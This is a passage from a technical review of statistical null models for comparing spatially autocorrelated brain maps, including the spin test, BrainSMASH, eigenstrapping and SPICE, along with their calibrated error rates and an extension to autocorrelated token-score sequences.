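Here *N* is the number of locations, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the value at location *i*, and *x̄* is the mean. The weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> is larger for locations closer together, and *W* is the sum of all the weights. The sum in the numerator counts each pair of locations twice, once in each order. *I* is positive when nearby locations tend to have values on the same side of the mean.

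The variogram instead measures how different two values typically are at each distance *h*:

γ(*h*) = the average of ½(*x*<sub>i</sub> - *x*<sub>j</sub>)² over all pairs a distance *h* apart

For example, suppose four locations lie in a row, 1 mm apart, with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adjacent pairs have a weight of 1 and all other pairs have a weight of 0. The deviations from the mean are -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the products for adjacent pairs are 0.75, -0.25 and 0.75. These products sum to 2.5 when each pair is counted in both orders. *W* is 6 and the squared deviations sum to 5, so *I* = (4/6) × (2.5/5) = 0.33. The table compares this map with a rearrangement of the same values.

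| Map | Moran's *I* | γ at 1 mm | γ at 2 mm | γ at 3 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | -1 | 2.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The variogram of a smooth map rises with distance because nearby locations differ less than distant ones, while the variogram of pure noise is flat. Shuffling a large map brings Moran's *I*, a measure of spatial autocorrelation, close to zero on average. Moran's *I* ranged from 0.001 to 0.317 in Burt and colleagues' gene maps, but such values are comparable only if they are calculated with the same spatial weights.

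Researchers usually measure distance on the cortex along the folded surface, because two points on opposite sides of a fold can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. In a volume, they use straight-line distance.

### The spin test

Standard software can inflate the folded sheet of each hemisphere into a sphere. It represents the sheet as thousands of points, called vertices, and each vertex has a position on the sphere. The spin test uses these positions to move the whole map at once:

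1. Rotate all the vertices on the sphere by the same random rotation.
2. Give each original position the value of the nearest rotated vertex.
3. Correlate the rotated map with the other map, which stays in place.
4. Repeat with new rotations, usually at least 1,000 times.

A rotation preserves distances on the sphere, so neighbours stay neighbours. The rotated map keeps its smoothness and more complex features, such as stripes and sharp borders, but in new places. Rotation preserves distances on the real cortex only approximately, because inflating the cortical sheet into a sphere stretches some parts more than others.

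When a map covers both hemispheres, the two spheres should rotate as mirror images so that a symmetrical map stays symmetrical. BrainSpace, a toolbox for analysing brain maps, flips the rotation for the right hemisphere when the surfaces come from FreeSurfer, a common program for building them.

The random rotations must be evenly distributed, which is easy to get wrong. neuromapr's *Rotation Methods for Spin Tests* requires them to cover the full range of possible rotations, with an axis equally likely to point in any direction. Drawing three rotation angles evenly doesn't achieve this, for much the same reason that drawing latitudes evenly puts too many points near the poles. The code page *spin test* (2018) records a correction in July 2018, three months after the first release, to a method that had favoured certain rotations.

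#### The medial wall

Each sphere has a patch with no cortical data, called the medial wall. The cortical sheet has an opening on the inner side of each hemisphere, where it meets the rest of the brain, and the software closes this opening with the patch to make a sphere.

One widely used surface has 32,492 vertices per hemisphere. In the left hemisphere, 29,696 of these belong to the cortex and the other 2,796 make up the medial wall, which has no data. A rotation moves this empty patch onto the cortex and moves some real values into the wall, where they are lost. If the old and new positions of the wall don't overlap, about 9 percent of the cortex has no value in the rotated map.

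Since August 2020, the *spin test* code has marked the medial wall as missing by default and excluded those vertices from the correlation. Each null correlation therefore covers a slightly different part of the cortex, while the observed correlation covers all of it.

#### Variants for parcels

Parcels have different shapes, so a rotation rarely moves one exactly onto another. *Spatial null models*, which accompanies a 2021 comparison of these methods by Markello and Misic, describes five ways to reassign the values. Four are named after researchers who used them, and the fifth, Hungarian, after its matching algorithm.

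| Variant | New value of a parcel | Effect on the set of values | Medial wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vázquez-Rodríguez | Value of the parcel with the nearest rotated centre | Some repeat, others disappear | Nearest parcel fills the gap |
| Váša | One-to-one matching of centres, fixing the most distant pair first | Unchanged | Ignored |
| Hungarian | One-to-one matching with the smallest total cost in distance | Unchanged | Ignored |
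| Baum | Most common value among the rotated vertices inside it | Some may repeat | Parcels wholly inside the rotated wall drop out |
| Cornblath | Average of the rotated vertices inside it | Slightly different | Parcels wholly inside the rotated wall drop out |

One-to-one matching keeps every value but can disturb the map's smoothness, because parcels that rotate into the medial wall must be moved to the part of the cortex that the rotated wall now covers, which may be far away. Averaging keeps neighbours together but blends their values, which makes extreme values less extreme.

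### Variogram matching with BrainSMASH

The spin test needs a sphere, so it doesn't suit a volume of voxels. Burt and colleagues adapted a method from geostatistics that needs only the distances between locations, and released it as BrainSMASH. BrainSMASH's *Approach* sets out the procedure:

1. Compute the variogram of the original map.
2. Shuffle the map's values across all locations.
3. Smooth the shuffled map by replacing each value with a weighted average over its *k* nearest neighbours. By default, the weights fall exponentially with distance.
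4. Compute the variogram of the smoothed map, γ<sub>s</sub>, and find the numbers α and β for which βγ<sub>s</sub>(*h*) + α best fits the original variogram.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other values of *k*, and keep the one with the smallest squared error.
6. Compute the surrogate as √|β| × the smoothed map + √|α| × random noise with a variance of 1.

Step 6 takes square roots because the variogram is based on squared differences between locations. Multiplying a map by 2 doubles every difference, so it multiplies the variogram by 4. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the variogram by 0.09 at every distance. If the fit gives β = 4 and α = 0.09, the program therefore doubles the smoothed map and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

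If α is negative, the fit requires a lower variogram, but step 6 still adds noise, which makes the surrogate too rough. This is one reason users should plot the surrogates' variograms against the original's before trusting the p-value.

By default, BrainSMASH tries neighbourhoods containing 10 to 90 percent of all locations. It fits the variogram only over the shortest quarter of the distances, because autocorrelation is mainly a local effect, so the surrogates may match the original map's smoothness less well over longer distances. The method also assumes that the map's values are normally distributed and that their statistics are the same everywhere (stationarity).

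Shuffling and smoothing change the range of values. An optional last step ranks the surrogate's locations by value and assigns them the original map's values in the same order. This restores the original distribution of values exactly but can alter the variogram slightly.

The procedure destroys the pattern's location and any complex structure that the variogram doesn't measure. Its main practical drawback is its computational demands. Storing the distances between all pairs of roughly 30,000 vertices takes about 4 GB of memory. For maps of this size, Burt and colleagues kept only the distances from each vertex to its 1,000 nearest neighbours and fitted the variogram on 1,000 randomly chosen vertices.

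Each surrogate is a complete map, so researchers can run it through an entire analysis, not only a correlation. Burt and colleagues did this for a common type of genetic study, which finds the genes whose activity most resembles a brain map and then checks which biological functions are overrepresented among them. Even random surrogates produced many statistically significant functions. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the real map's result with the results from its surrogates. For a brain-age map, they could compare the average age gap inside a region that a disease is known to damage.

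### Moran spectral randomisation

Ecologists developed another method, Moran spectral randomisation, that needs only distances. It splits a map into patterns of different smoothness and recombines them at random.

It starts with a matrix of weights, usually one divided by the distance between two locations. After centring the matrix to remove the overall mean, the program computes its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is itself a map. If we replace every value in it with the weighted sum of all the values, using the centred weights, we get the same map multiplied by a constant, its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues are broad, smooth patterns, and those with low eigenvalues are patchier. The commonest version of the algorithm then works as follows:

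1. Write the map as its mean plus a sum of eigenvectors, with a coefficient *c*<sub>k</sub> for eigenvector *k*.
2. Flip the sign of each coefficient with a probability of one half.
3. Add the eigenvectors up again with the new coefficients, and restore the mean.

To see why this keeps the smoothness, write λ<sub>k</sub> for the eigenvalues. In terms of the coefficients, Moran's *I* is

*I* = (*N*/*W*) × Σ λ<sub>k</sub>*c*<sub>k</sub>² / Σ *c*<sub>k</sub>²

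The coefficients appear only as squares, so flipping their signs leaves *I* exactly the same if we compute it with the same weights. The map's variance also stays the same. The flips disrupt how the patterns are arranged relative to one another, which breaks the map's alignment with other maps.

The method works on surfaces, parcels and volumes. For example, *Cognition emerges from phase dynamics of intrinsic coordination* uses the spin test for the cortex and Moran randomisation for the cerebellum and subcortical structures. The Moran weights are based on straight-line distances between voxels.

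Flipping the signs of eigenvector coefficients works badly when a few eigenvectors account for most of the map. The correlation between a surrogate and the original is Σ ±*c*<sub>k</sub>² / Σ *c*<sub>k</sub>², with a plus for each coefficient that keeps its sign and a minus for each one that flips. If one eigenvector accounts for 80 percent of the variance, this correlation is always at least 0.6 or at most -0.6, so every surrogate is close to the original or its negative. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* that this happens often and can give a null distribution with several peaks.

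### Eigenstrapping

Koussis and colleagues' own method, eigenstrapping, also breaks a map into patterns, but it uses the shape of the brain and allows many more combinations. Its patterns are geometric eigenmodes, which resemble the standing waves on a drum. They are the solutions of

Δψ = -λψ

where Δ measures how a pattern curves along the surface and a larger λ means a shorter wavelength. On a perfect sphere, the modes come in groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on, and all modes in a group have the same wavelength. The cortex isn't a sphere, so wavelengths within a group are similar but not identical. The algorithm corrects for this:

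1. Compute the modes of the surface and sort them into groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on.
2. Find the coefficient of each mode in the original map.
3. Divide each mode by the square root of its λ, so that all modes in a group are on an equal footing.
4. Rotate the modes within each group by a random rotation, using a different one for each group.
5. Undo the scaling from step 3.
6. Add the rotated modes up with the original coefficients.

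Apart from the small correction for unequal wavelengths, rotating the modes has the same effect as rotating the coefficients. Rotation might change a group's coefficients from 3, 0 and 0 to 1, 2 and 2. The squares sum to 9 either way, so the surrogate has as much variation at that wavelength as the original. Sign flips could only change 3, 0 and 0 to -3, 0 and 0.

A surface with 32,492 vertices has 32,491 modes, so Koussis and colleagues usually use only some of them. They recommend 200 to 500 for typical smoothed maps of brain activity. The program can leave out the part of the map that the chosen modes can't reproduce, or shuffle it and add it back. It can also restore the original values by rank, as BrainSMASH does.

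The method has one free setting, the number of modes, which matters most for very smooth maps. Koussis and colleagues used three to eight modes for the smoothest maps in their simulations. With three, every surrogate mixes the same three broad patterns, so only a very strong correlation could stand out.

Eigenstrapping also avoids the gap left by the medial wall. The program computes the modes on the open cortical sheet, with each mode's slope set to zero at the edge, so every surrogate covers the whole cortex. For deeper structures, it computes the modes on a tetrahedral mesh that fills the volume. Koussis and colleagues did this for the thalamus, hippocampus and striatum.

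The random rotations preserve the amount of variation at each wavelength but break the relation between wavelengths. Koussis and colleagues showed how this differs from the spin test by projecting a picture of a face onto the cortex. The spin test moved and distorted the face but left its features largely intact, while eigenstrapping turned it into a blotchy pattern of similar smoothness. They argue that this doesn't affect a test of linear correlation, and that the more thorough randomisation makes surrogates less likely to nearly line up with the original.

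### The SPICE test

All the methods so far alter a map, so each has to decide which of its properties to keep. Weinstein, Vandekar and colleagues (2021), in *A simple permutation‐based test of intermodal correspondence*, leave the maps alone and change which person they belong to. Their SPICE test requires both kinds of map for every person in a group:

1. Correlate each person's first map with the same person's second map, and average the correlations over all people. Call the result *A*<sub>0</sub>.
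2. Shuffle the second maps among the people and compute the average again.
3. Repeat step 2, for example 999 times.
4. Compute *p* as the share of averages, including *A*<sub>0</sub> itself, that are at least as far from zero as *A*<sub>0</sub>.

The shuffling in SPICE breaks only the link between two maps of the same brain. Every map keeps its smoothness, borders and complex patterns, and the test does not require the maps to be stationary. But the shuffling also changes the null hypothesis, so SPICE tests whether a person's two maps match each other better than they match other people's maps.

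For example, suppose two measures both peak in the visual cortex in everybody, and differences between people are random. The average maps correlate strongly, but one person's two maps match no better than maps from two different people, so SPICE should not find a significant match. Now suppose the average maps are unrelated, but people with an unusually high value of one measure in some brain region also tend to have a high value of the other there. SPICE can detect this relationship, which comparing the average maps would miss.

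Wang and colleagues got very different results from three tests when they compared cortical thickness with sulcal depth, the depth of the cortex's folds, in 900 people. With the cortex divided into parcels, the average maps correlated at 0.10 to 0.14. These correlations were not significant under the spin test or BrainSMASH, with p-values from 0.06 to 0.23, but SPICE gave *p* = 0.001 in every comparison. Thickness and depth are evidently linked within individuals, even though the similarity of their average maps could result from smoothness.

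Their analysis also shows that SPICE will not detect a tendency for people with a thicker cortex overall to have deeper folds overall, because a correlation across locations does not depend on each map's average level.

Shared artifacts are a bigger concern when both maps come from the same scan. Head movement, or poor alignment with the standard brain, could distort a person's two maps in the same places and make them match each other better than they match a stranger's. Age can have a similar effect in a study of brain-age maps, since it influences both the predicted ages and the anatomy. Shuffling maps only among people of similar age would reduce this problem. Weinstein and colleagues plan to study this kind of restricted shuffling for cases where people aren't interchangeable.

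### Choosing a method

Which methods can be used depends partly on whether the data lie on a surface or in a volume. A voxel-level brain-age map is a volume, so the spin test applies only if the researcher first transfers the cortical values to a surface. *Spatial nulls for significance testing*, the guide to the neuromaps toolbox for comparing brain maps, lists three of the toolbox's null models as suitable for volumes but warns that they are slow. Its example has 224,705 voxels, which gives about 50 billion pairwise distances, or 200 GB at four bytes each. The guide advises restricting the map to grey matter first.

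*Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* adapts the spin test to structures beneath the cortex by giving the striatum, thalamus and globus pallidus their own spheres. *The role of network connectivity and transcriptomic vulnerability*, a recent study of multiple sclerosis, uses spins for the cortex but shuffles the labels of the deeper structures. Shuffling is less harmful with a few large structures than with thousands of voxels, but the left and right copies of a structure often have similar values, so treating them as independent can still make the p-value too small.

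Computing time may also matter for a surface map. On one processor thread, Koussis and colleagues needed on the order of 100 seconds to generate 1,000 surrogates with the spin test, 1,000 seconds with eigenstrapping and 10,000 seconds with BrainSMASH.

Dividing the map into parcels makes every method faster, but it can change the result. In the neuromaps example, a map of cognitive functions and a map of gene activity correlate at 0.339 across vertices, with *p* = 0.178. Across 148 parcels, the correlation rises to 0.416, but *p* also rises, to 0.376. Averaging within parcels removes fine detail, which can strengthen chance correlations as much as real ones. Wang and colleagues found that the link between average thickness and depth was significant across vertices but not across parcels, under both the spin test and BrainSMASH. As with agreement between training runs, the test should use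 the same level of detail as the claim.

Even fewer methods are suitable when a claim concerns only part of the cortex. The spin test doesn't suit a small region, because rotation moves the region's values elsewhere. BrainSMASH can work within a region, but Weinstein and colleagues found that its surrogates didn't match the original variogram in five of seven functional networks, which consist of irregular and often disconnected patches. SPICE avoids these problems because it doesn't rearrange anything within a map.

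SPICE can't be used if one of the maps exists only as a group average, as with gene maps based on a few donated brains. If each person has both maps, SPICE can test the link within individuals, and a surrogate method can test the average maps.

With many people, another option is the bootstrap that Wang and colleagues propose. They repeatedly resample the people with replacement and recompute the correlation between the average maps. For thickness and depth in the left hemisphere, this gave a vertex-level 95 percent confidence interval of 0.160 to 0.167, which shows that the correlation is a stable feature of the population. But two unrelated smooth maps will also have a stable correlation that is rarely exactly zero, so the bootstrap can't replace surrogates for testing whether smoothness alone could explain the match.

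Even suitable methods can give different results on the same data. Koussis and colleagues used three null models to compare the main pattern of gene activity with a map of cognitive functions. After correction for multiple tests, *p* was 0.008 with BrainSMASH, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenstrapping. A researcher who tried all three and reported only the lowest would have a significant result, so researchers should choose the method and which map to randomise before calculating any p-values.

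## Checking whether surrogate-map tests keep their promised error rate

When three null models give p-values from 0.008 to 0.39 for the same pair of maps, researchers can't tell from real data which one to believe, because nobody knows whether the maps are related. They therefore try each test on pairs of artificial maps generated independently of each other. If the test works, about 5 percent of these unrelated pairs will have *p* < 0.05.

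### How to calibrate a test

The artificial maps usually come from Gaussian random fields, which are random patterns with an adjustable smoothness. The procedure is short:

1. Generate two maps independently, with the chosen smoothness.
2. Run the complete test on the pair and record the p-value.
3. Repeat this for hundreds of pairs.
4. Compute the share of p-values below 0.05, which is the false positive rate.

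Even a perfect test will rarely give exactly 5 percent. With *n* pairs, its measured rate should fall in this range about 95 percent of the time:

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/*n*)

*Null map performance*, a benchmark for the brain-mapping toolbox NiSpace, uses 500 pairs, which gives a range of 3.1 to 6.9 percent. With 100 pairs the range would be 0.7 to 9.3 percent, too wide to detect a test whose true rate is 8 percent.

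NiSpace found that plain shuffling gives false positive rates of 60 to 70 percent at the smoothness of typical brain maps. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The benchmark estimates that a correlation between such maps has only about 10 degrees of freedom, whether the brain is divided into 70 parcels or 400. Correlations between unrelated maps then have a standard deviation of about 0.3. But shuffling 200 parcels gives a null distribution with a standard deviation of 0.07, so any correlation beyond ±0.14 looks significant, and that includes about two-thirds of unrelated pairs. With 400 parcels, the share rises to about three-quarters.

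### Comparing the null models

Markello and Misic (2021) compared ten methods, which *Spatial null models* describes. Two of them, the ordinary significance formula and plain shuffling, ignore smoothness. Five are versions of the spin test for parcels. The other three are BrainSMASH, Moran spectral randomisation, and an earlier method by some of the researchers who developed BrainSMASH.

*Simulated data analyses* describes making the maps by generating three-dimensional random fields with a smoothness setting between 0.0 (pure noise) and 3.0 (very smooth), projecting them onto the cortex, and keeping pairs that correlated at about 0.15. Holding the correlation fixed makes the effect of smoothness easy to see.

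Their advice in *Recommendations for spatial nulls* depends on the data:

- For parcels, the Cornblath version of the spin test had the lowest error rate most consistently, though the Baum and Vázquez-Rodríguez versions were very similar.
- For vertices, they recommend the original spin test.
- For volumes, structures beneath the cortex and single regions, BrainSMASH and Moran randomisation did about equally well, but BrainSMASH was the only realistic choice for high-resolution volumes because the Moran calculation became too large.

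They also suggest running several null models, reporting all the results, and perhaps interpreting only those that most of the models support.

None of the methods is safe at every level of smoothness. Koussis and colleagues cite the 2021 comparison as finding false positive rates two to ten times too high on very smooth maps. They reused its design with correlations that varied randomly around zero, and generated 1,000 pairs of maps at each of seven smoothness settings. The spin test's false positive rate rose from 5.7 percent for pure noise to 7.4 percent at a smoothness of 2.0 and 12.3 percent at 3.0 (their summary table gives a maximum of 13.5). BrainSMASH reached 29.2 percent at 2.0 and 36.3 percent at 3.0. Their own method, eigenstrapping, stayed between 2.1 and 5.6 percent.

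Koussis and colleagues found that BrainSMASH's surrogates for real maps were too rough over long distances. This makes the null distribution too narrow, which could explain BrainSMASH's high error rates. The comparison also somewhat favoured eigenstrapping, because its developers matched the number of modes to the smoothness of the simulated maps, from 2,500 for the roughest to as few as three for the smoothest, but tuned BrainSMASH by eye.

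BrainSMASH is the only realistic method in Markello and Misic's recommendations for large volumes such as a voxel-level brain-age map, but it produced the most false positives in these later simulations. The simulations used the cortical surface, so the rates in a volume could be different, but a small p-value from BrainSMASH still needs checking.

NiSpace compares the smoothness of real maps with that of simulated ones. With 200 parcels, simulated maps had an average Moran's *I* of 0.04 at a smoothness of 1.0, 0.10 at 2.0 and 0.14 at 3.0. The 49 PET maps averaged 0.08, in the range where the toolbox's default method had roughly the right error rate. But 23 maps of cortical features averaged 0.12, and one large set of gene maps averaged 0.13. These are closer to the very smooth simulated maps, for which every method in the benchmark had too many false positives. Brain-age maps from networks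 with large receptive fields may well be this smooth too.

Tests that preserve smoothness can also produce too many false positives on maps that have none. NiSpace found this on pure noise, where an ordinary significance test already works. Moran randomisation also needed many eigenvectors for rough maps and few for smooth ones, so a setting that is correct for one map can be wrong for another.

### Why the spin test has too many false positives

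Bazinet and colleagues traced the spin test's false positives to the stretching that occurs when software inflates the folded cortex into a sphere. They generated 1,000 maps at each of six smoothness levels, once directly on the sphere and once on the cortex. They then tested each map against the other 999 at its level, using 1,000 rotations, and calculated its false positive rate.

The average rate was 5 percent at every smoothness level for maps made on the sphere, but it rose with smoothness for maps made on the cortex. Better software can't remove the stretching entirely, because no mapping between surfaces with different curvature can preserve all distances.

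The rotated maps were therefore slightly less smooth than they should have been. Moran's *I* changed by an average of 0.0007 for maps made on the sphere and 0.03 for maps made on the cortex. Maps that lost more autocorrelation when rotated also had more false positives (correlation 0.76).

The same test can be too lenient for one map and too strict for another. Bazinet and colleagues compared the Moran's *I* of 28 real brain maps with that of their rotated copies. For a map of the serotonin transporter, Moran's *I* was 2.1 standard deviations above the average of its copies, so a spin test probably gives p-values that are too small. For a map of cerebral blood volume, it was 1.6 standard deviations below, which suggests p-values that are too large.

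They fix this by discarding the worst rotations. They generated 10,000 rotations and scored each by how well the distances between vertices before and after rotation correlated. Removing the worst 77.5 percent, which left rotations with a correlation of at least 0.64, lowered the false positive rate to about 5 percent. Removing more pushed it below 5 percent, perhaps because the remaining rotated maps were too similar to the original. Discarding rotations therefore increases the risk of missing a real effect. Bazinet and colleagues also warn that 77.5 percent may not be right for other data.

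Another reason not to copy that figure is that their cortical maps were smooth in straight-line distance, so two points on opposite sides of a narrow fold had similar values. This suits a scan blurred in three dimensions. A biological property that changes gradually along the cortical sheet is smooth in a different way, and inflating the sheet may distort that smoothness less.

### Stationarity

Like BrainSMASH, the spin test assumes that a map is stationary, meaning it has the same variance and smoothness everywhere. A map with broad patches at the front of the brain and fine speckle at the back violates this assumption.

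For example, two unrelated maps might each have 10,000 points, with the front half divided into four equal-sized patches that each have a single value, and every point in the back half having its own independent value. Chance correlations between such maps have a standard deviation of about 0.25, nearly all of it due to the four patches. If one map is rotated so that its patches line up with the other map's back half, the standard deviation falls to 0.01, because each patch is then compared with 1,250 independent values that average out. A null distribution containing many such rotations would be too narrow, and the test would produce too many false positives.

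The test can also be too conservative. If one map is smooth at the front and the other at the back, chance correlations between them are tiny, but some rotations align the two smooth regions and produce larger ones. The null distribution is then too wide, and the test misses real effects.

Koussis and colleagues ran a similar test of eigenstrapping. They joined the front half of a smooth map to the back half of a rougher one and increased the difference in smoothness step by step. The false positive rate stayed near 5 percent up to a difference of 0.7 on their smoothness scale (for example, 2.2 at the front and 1.5 at the back) and rose at larger differences. They consider this tolerance enough for most real maps.

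Spatial dependence varies across real brain maps. Leech, Vos De Wael and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in spatial dependencies across the cortical mantle*, found that it differs between primary cortex, which handles sensation and movement, and association cortex. Wang and colleagues likewise found that variograms differed greatly between regions of the maps they studied. A test with the right error rate on uniformly smooth simulated maps may therefore have the wrong one on real maps.

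### What each test takes as its null hypothesis

Wang and colleagues go further and question what should count as a false positive. They start by splitting the value of a map at location *v* in person *s* into parts:

*X*<sub>vs</sub> = μ + α<sub>v</sub> + β<sub>s</sub> + η<sub>v</sub>ω<sub>s</sub> + ε<sub>vs</sub>

Here μ is the overall average and α<sub>v</sub> is the population pattern shared by everybody. The subject shift β<sub>s</sub> raises or lowers one person's whole map. The interaction is a common pattern of individual variation, η<sub>v</sub>, multiplied by how strongly the person shows it, ω<sub>s</sub>. The residual ε<sub>vs</sub> is whatever remains.

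Suppose the average cortex is 2.60 mm thick and one location is usually 0.30 mm thicker than that. One person's cortex is 0.10 mm thinner everywhere, their share of the common pattern adds 0.05 mm at this location, and 0.02 mm is left over. The measured thickness there is 2.87 mm.

In these terms, the spin test and BrainSMASH both test the null hypothesis that the population patterns of the two maps are uncorrelated. SPICE tests a different one, that the interaction and residual in one map are independent of those in the other. A significant SPICE result doesn't show which of these parts is responsible. In simulations with 100 people, SPICE almost always detected residuals that correlated at only 0.1, but was much less sensitive to a correlation between the interactions.

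Two comparisons of real brain maps show that the same p-value can reflect different patterns of correlation. SPICE gave a *p* of 0.001 both for cortical thickness against sulcal depth and for brain activity during a language task against activity during movement. For thickness and depth, the residuals correlated at 0.30 to 0.39 and the interactions showed no clear relation. For the two tasks, the interactions correlated positively, with confidence intervals between 0.17 and 0.35, and the residuals had a weak negative correlation.

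Wang and colleagues also compared the spin test, BrainSMASH and their bootstrap. With stationary population maps, mild smoothness and many locations, the three had very similar false positive rates and similar power (the chance of detecting a real effect). With non-stationary maps, the bootstrap kept its error rate near 5 percent, but the spin test and BrainSMASH rarely found a relation even when the population patterns were correlated. Wang and colleagues conclude that both tests are conservative for such maps.

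That conclusion depends on how one defines chance. Suppose two independently generated random fields happen to correlate at 0.3. Markello and Misic would count a significant result as a false positive, because the process that generated the maps did not relate them. Wang and colleagues treat each population map as a fixed fact about the population, so for them a significant result is correct because the two maps do correlate at 0.3.

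Both definitions are coherent, but they suit different questions. A researcher needs the first definition to find out whether a brain-age map follows an anatomical map more closely than equally smooth, unrelated maps do.

In the non-stationary simulation, Wang and colleagues produced each nonzero correlation by choosing a rotation of the average thickness map that gave the desired match with sulcal depth. The spin test builds its null distribution from such rotations, so it should classify most of these correlations as nonsignificant. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the two kinds of test disagree, but weaker evidence that the spin test misses biologically meaningful relations.

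### Simulating your own null case

Error rates depend on the maps, the grid and the settings, so a published rate is only a rough guide. A researcher with a surprising p-value can calibrate the test for their own data using artificial pairs of maps. These pairs should have the same smoothness, missing areas and parcels as the real maps and, if possible, the same regional differences in smoothness.

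The generator should not share the assumptions of the test. In Bazinet and colleagues' first experiment, for example, the spin test looked perfect on maps made on a sphere. BrainSMASH would likewise do well on unrelated maps generated by BrainSMASH. For a brain-age study, maps of measurements from real scans would be a useful second check, provided the researcher has good reason to think the measurements are unrelated.

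The simulation also has to use the same test statistic as the real analysis. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes* tested whether simulated brain maps were associated with sets of genes. Rotating the brain map preserved its smoothness, but with some ways of combining the genes' correlations, a few random brain maps were significantly associated with every simulated gene set. Checking only a simple correlation between two maps would have missed this problem.

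If too many null pairs are significant, the researcher can change the method or lower the cut-off. With 1,000 null pairs, setting the cut-off at the 50th smallest p-value makes about 5 percent of them significant. How well this correction works for real pairs depends on how closely the artificial pairs resemble them.

A test that never finds anything has a false positive rate of zero, so the researcher should also simulate pairs of maps with a known correlation of the size they hope to detect. Koussis and colleagues did this for correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. Eigenstrapping detected nearly all of them in rough maps, but its sensitivity fell in smooth maps, where chance alone often produces correlations of that size. If a brain-age map is that smooth, even a well-calibrated test may not be able to distinguish a real match from chance.

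Calibration can take a lot of computing. Running Markello and Misic's full set of simulations with a single command would take at least a month, according to *Simulated data analyses*. Checking one method at one smoothness level takes far less time, and the researcher can start with a coarser grid if the final claim is about large regions.

### A match that training created

A perfectly calibrated test can still give a small p-value for a training artifact. Suppose age is easier to predict in brain regions with more myelin. Predictions in those regions would shrink less towards the average age, so uncorrected brain-age maps would follow the myelin map even if no region had aged faster than another.

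Rotating the brain-age map would destroy the match, so the spin test would correctly detect that the two maps align. BrainSMASH and eigenstrapping could do the same. Adding people would narrow the bootstrap's confidence interval around the correlation, because the artifact is part of the population pattern.

SPICE does not guard against an artifact that follows each person's anatomy. For example, a network trained to segment tissue might also change its predicted age at tissue borders. The p-value would then be small because the alignment would again be real.

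These null models test whether two maps align, but not why they do. Most address only smoothness as an alternative explanation, but an artifact that follows anatomy could also produce the alignment. A control network trained on a signal spread evenly across the brain can help distinguish such an artifact from real regional differences. If the control network's map correlates with myelin at 0.40 and the real brain-age map does so at 0.45, most of the match could have arisen without any regional difference in ageing, however small the p-value for 0.45 is.

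## Applying surrogate tests to token sequences

Token scores can match an annotation by chance when both change slowly along the text, just as two smooth brain maps can match by chance. Statisticians call such a match a nonsense correlation when the two series run along time or text. In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer satirically reported that 70 percent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices, and The Transmitter uses his result to explain the error. The neural activity and the prices both changed slowly, so they could easily rise and fall together for a while.

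Suppose experts have underlined the harmful spans in a text. The annotation is then a series of ones (inside a span) and zeros (outside). A simple test statistic is *D*, the average score inside the spans minus the average score outside.

### Effective sample size

A series' first-lag correlation is the correlation between each value and the next one. Take two unrelated series with first-lag correlations *a* and *b*, and suppose that the autocorrelation in each fades by the same factor with every further step. Chance correlations between the two series then vary as much as they would with only

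*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n*(1 - *ab*)/(1 + *ab*)

independent values. The reason is that values *k* tokens apart correlate at *a*<sup>*k*</sup> in one series and *b*<sup>*k*</sup> in the other. Independent values would give chance correlations a variance of about 1/*n*. Autocorrelation multiplies this by the sum of the products over all distances in both directions, 1 + 2(*ab* + (*ab*)² + ...), which equals (1 + *ab*)/(1 - *ab*).

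If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the variance is 9.53 times as large, a figure that *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) also gives. A sequence of 1,000 tokens is then equivalent to about 105 independent tokens, and chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.10 instead of 0.03. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore only about one standard deviation from zero, rather than more than three. If *a* and *b* are both 0.95, the same 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 51.

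The formula depends on the product *ab*, so the effective sample size isn't reduced if only one of the series is autocorrelated. But annotated spans are always autocorrelated. A single 30-token span in a 400-token text has a first-lag correlation of about 0.96, and a 16-token moving average of pure noise has a first-lag correlation of about 0.94. The formula then gives an effective sample size of 20, which is somewhat too low because the autocorrelation of a moving average falls to zero in a straight line rather than fading gradually. Adding up the actual products of the two autocorrelations at each lag gives an effective sample size of about 31. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, analyse the same loss of information in brain scans recorded over time.

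Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, applied corrections of this kind to whole turns, rather than tokens, in conversations with language models. He tested 66 measures against labels for manipulation in 202 conversations. The measures' lag-1 autocorrelations ranged from -0.39 to 0.92 and were highest for running totals. Of 65 associations that were significant in an ordinary test corrected for multiple testing, 35 remained significant when he also allowed for dependence between turns.

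In Schessl's simulations, the ordinary test had roughly the right false positive rate when at least one series was independent from turn to turn, but up to 70.6 percent when neither was. The share of findings lost will differ in other datasets. One user supplied 79 percent of Schessl's data, and almost every finding survived in three public collections of dialogues.

In Schessl's own data, a bootstrap that resampled whole conversations was a stricter requirement than the formula for *n*<sub>eff</sub>, so the formula never decided the outcome. The bootstrap also allows for differences in average level between conversations.

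### Four ways to make a null series

The formula works for a correlation between two well-behaved series, but surrogate series work with any test statistic. The first three procedures below change the scores and leave the annotation in place. The analyst recomputes *D* after each change, then calculates a p-value with the Monte Carlo formula.

#### Circular shifts

1. Choose a random number *k* between 1 and *n* - 1.
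2. Move every score *k* tokens to the right.
3. Put the scores that run off the end back at the beginning, in the same order.

A circular shift is the closest counterpart to the spin test. It keeps every value and the shape of the series, except at the seam where the old end meets the old beginning. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) uses circular shifts to test whether two series, such as the firing of two neurons, are synchronised.

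A circular shift joins the end of a series to its start, which creates an artificial jump if the scores drift. A series that climbs from 0.1 to 0.4, for example, gets a sudden drop where the two ends meet. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated slowly drifting signals and found far more false positives with circular shifts than with shifts that don't wrap around.

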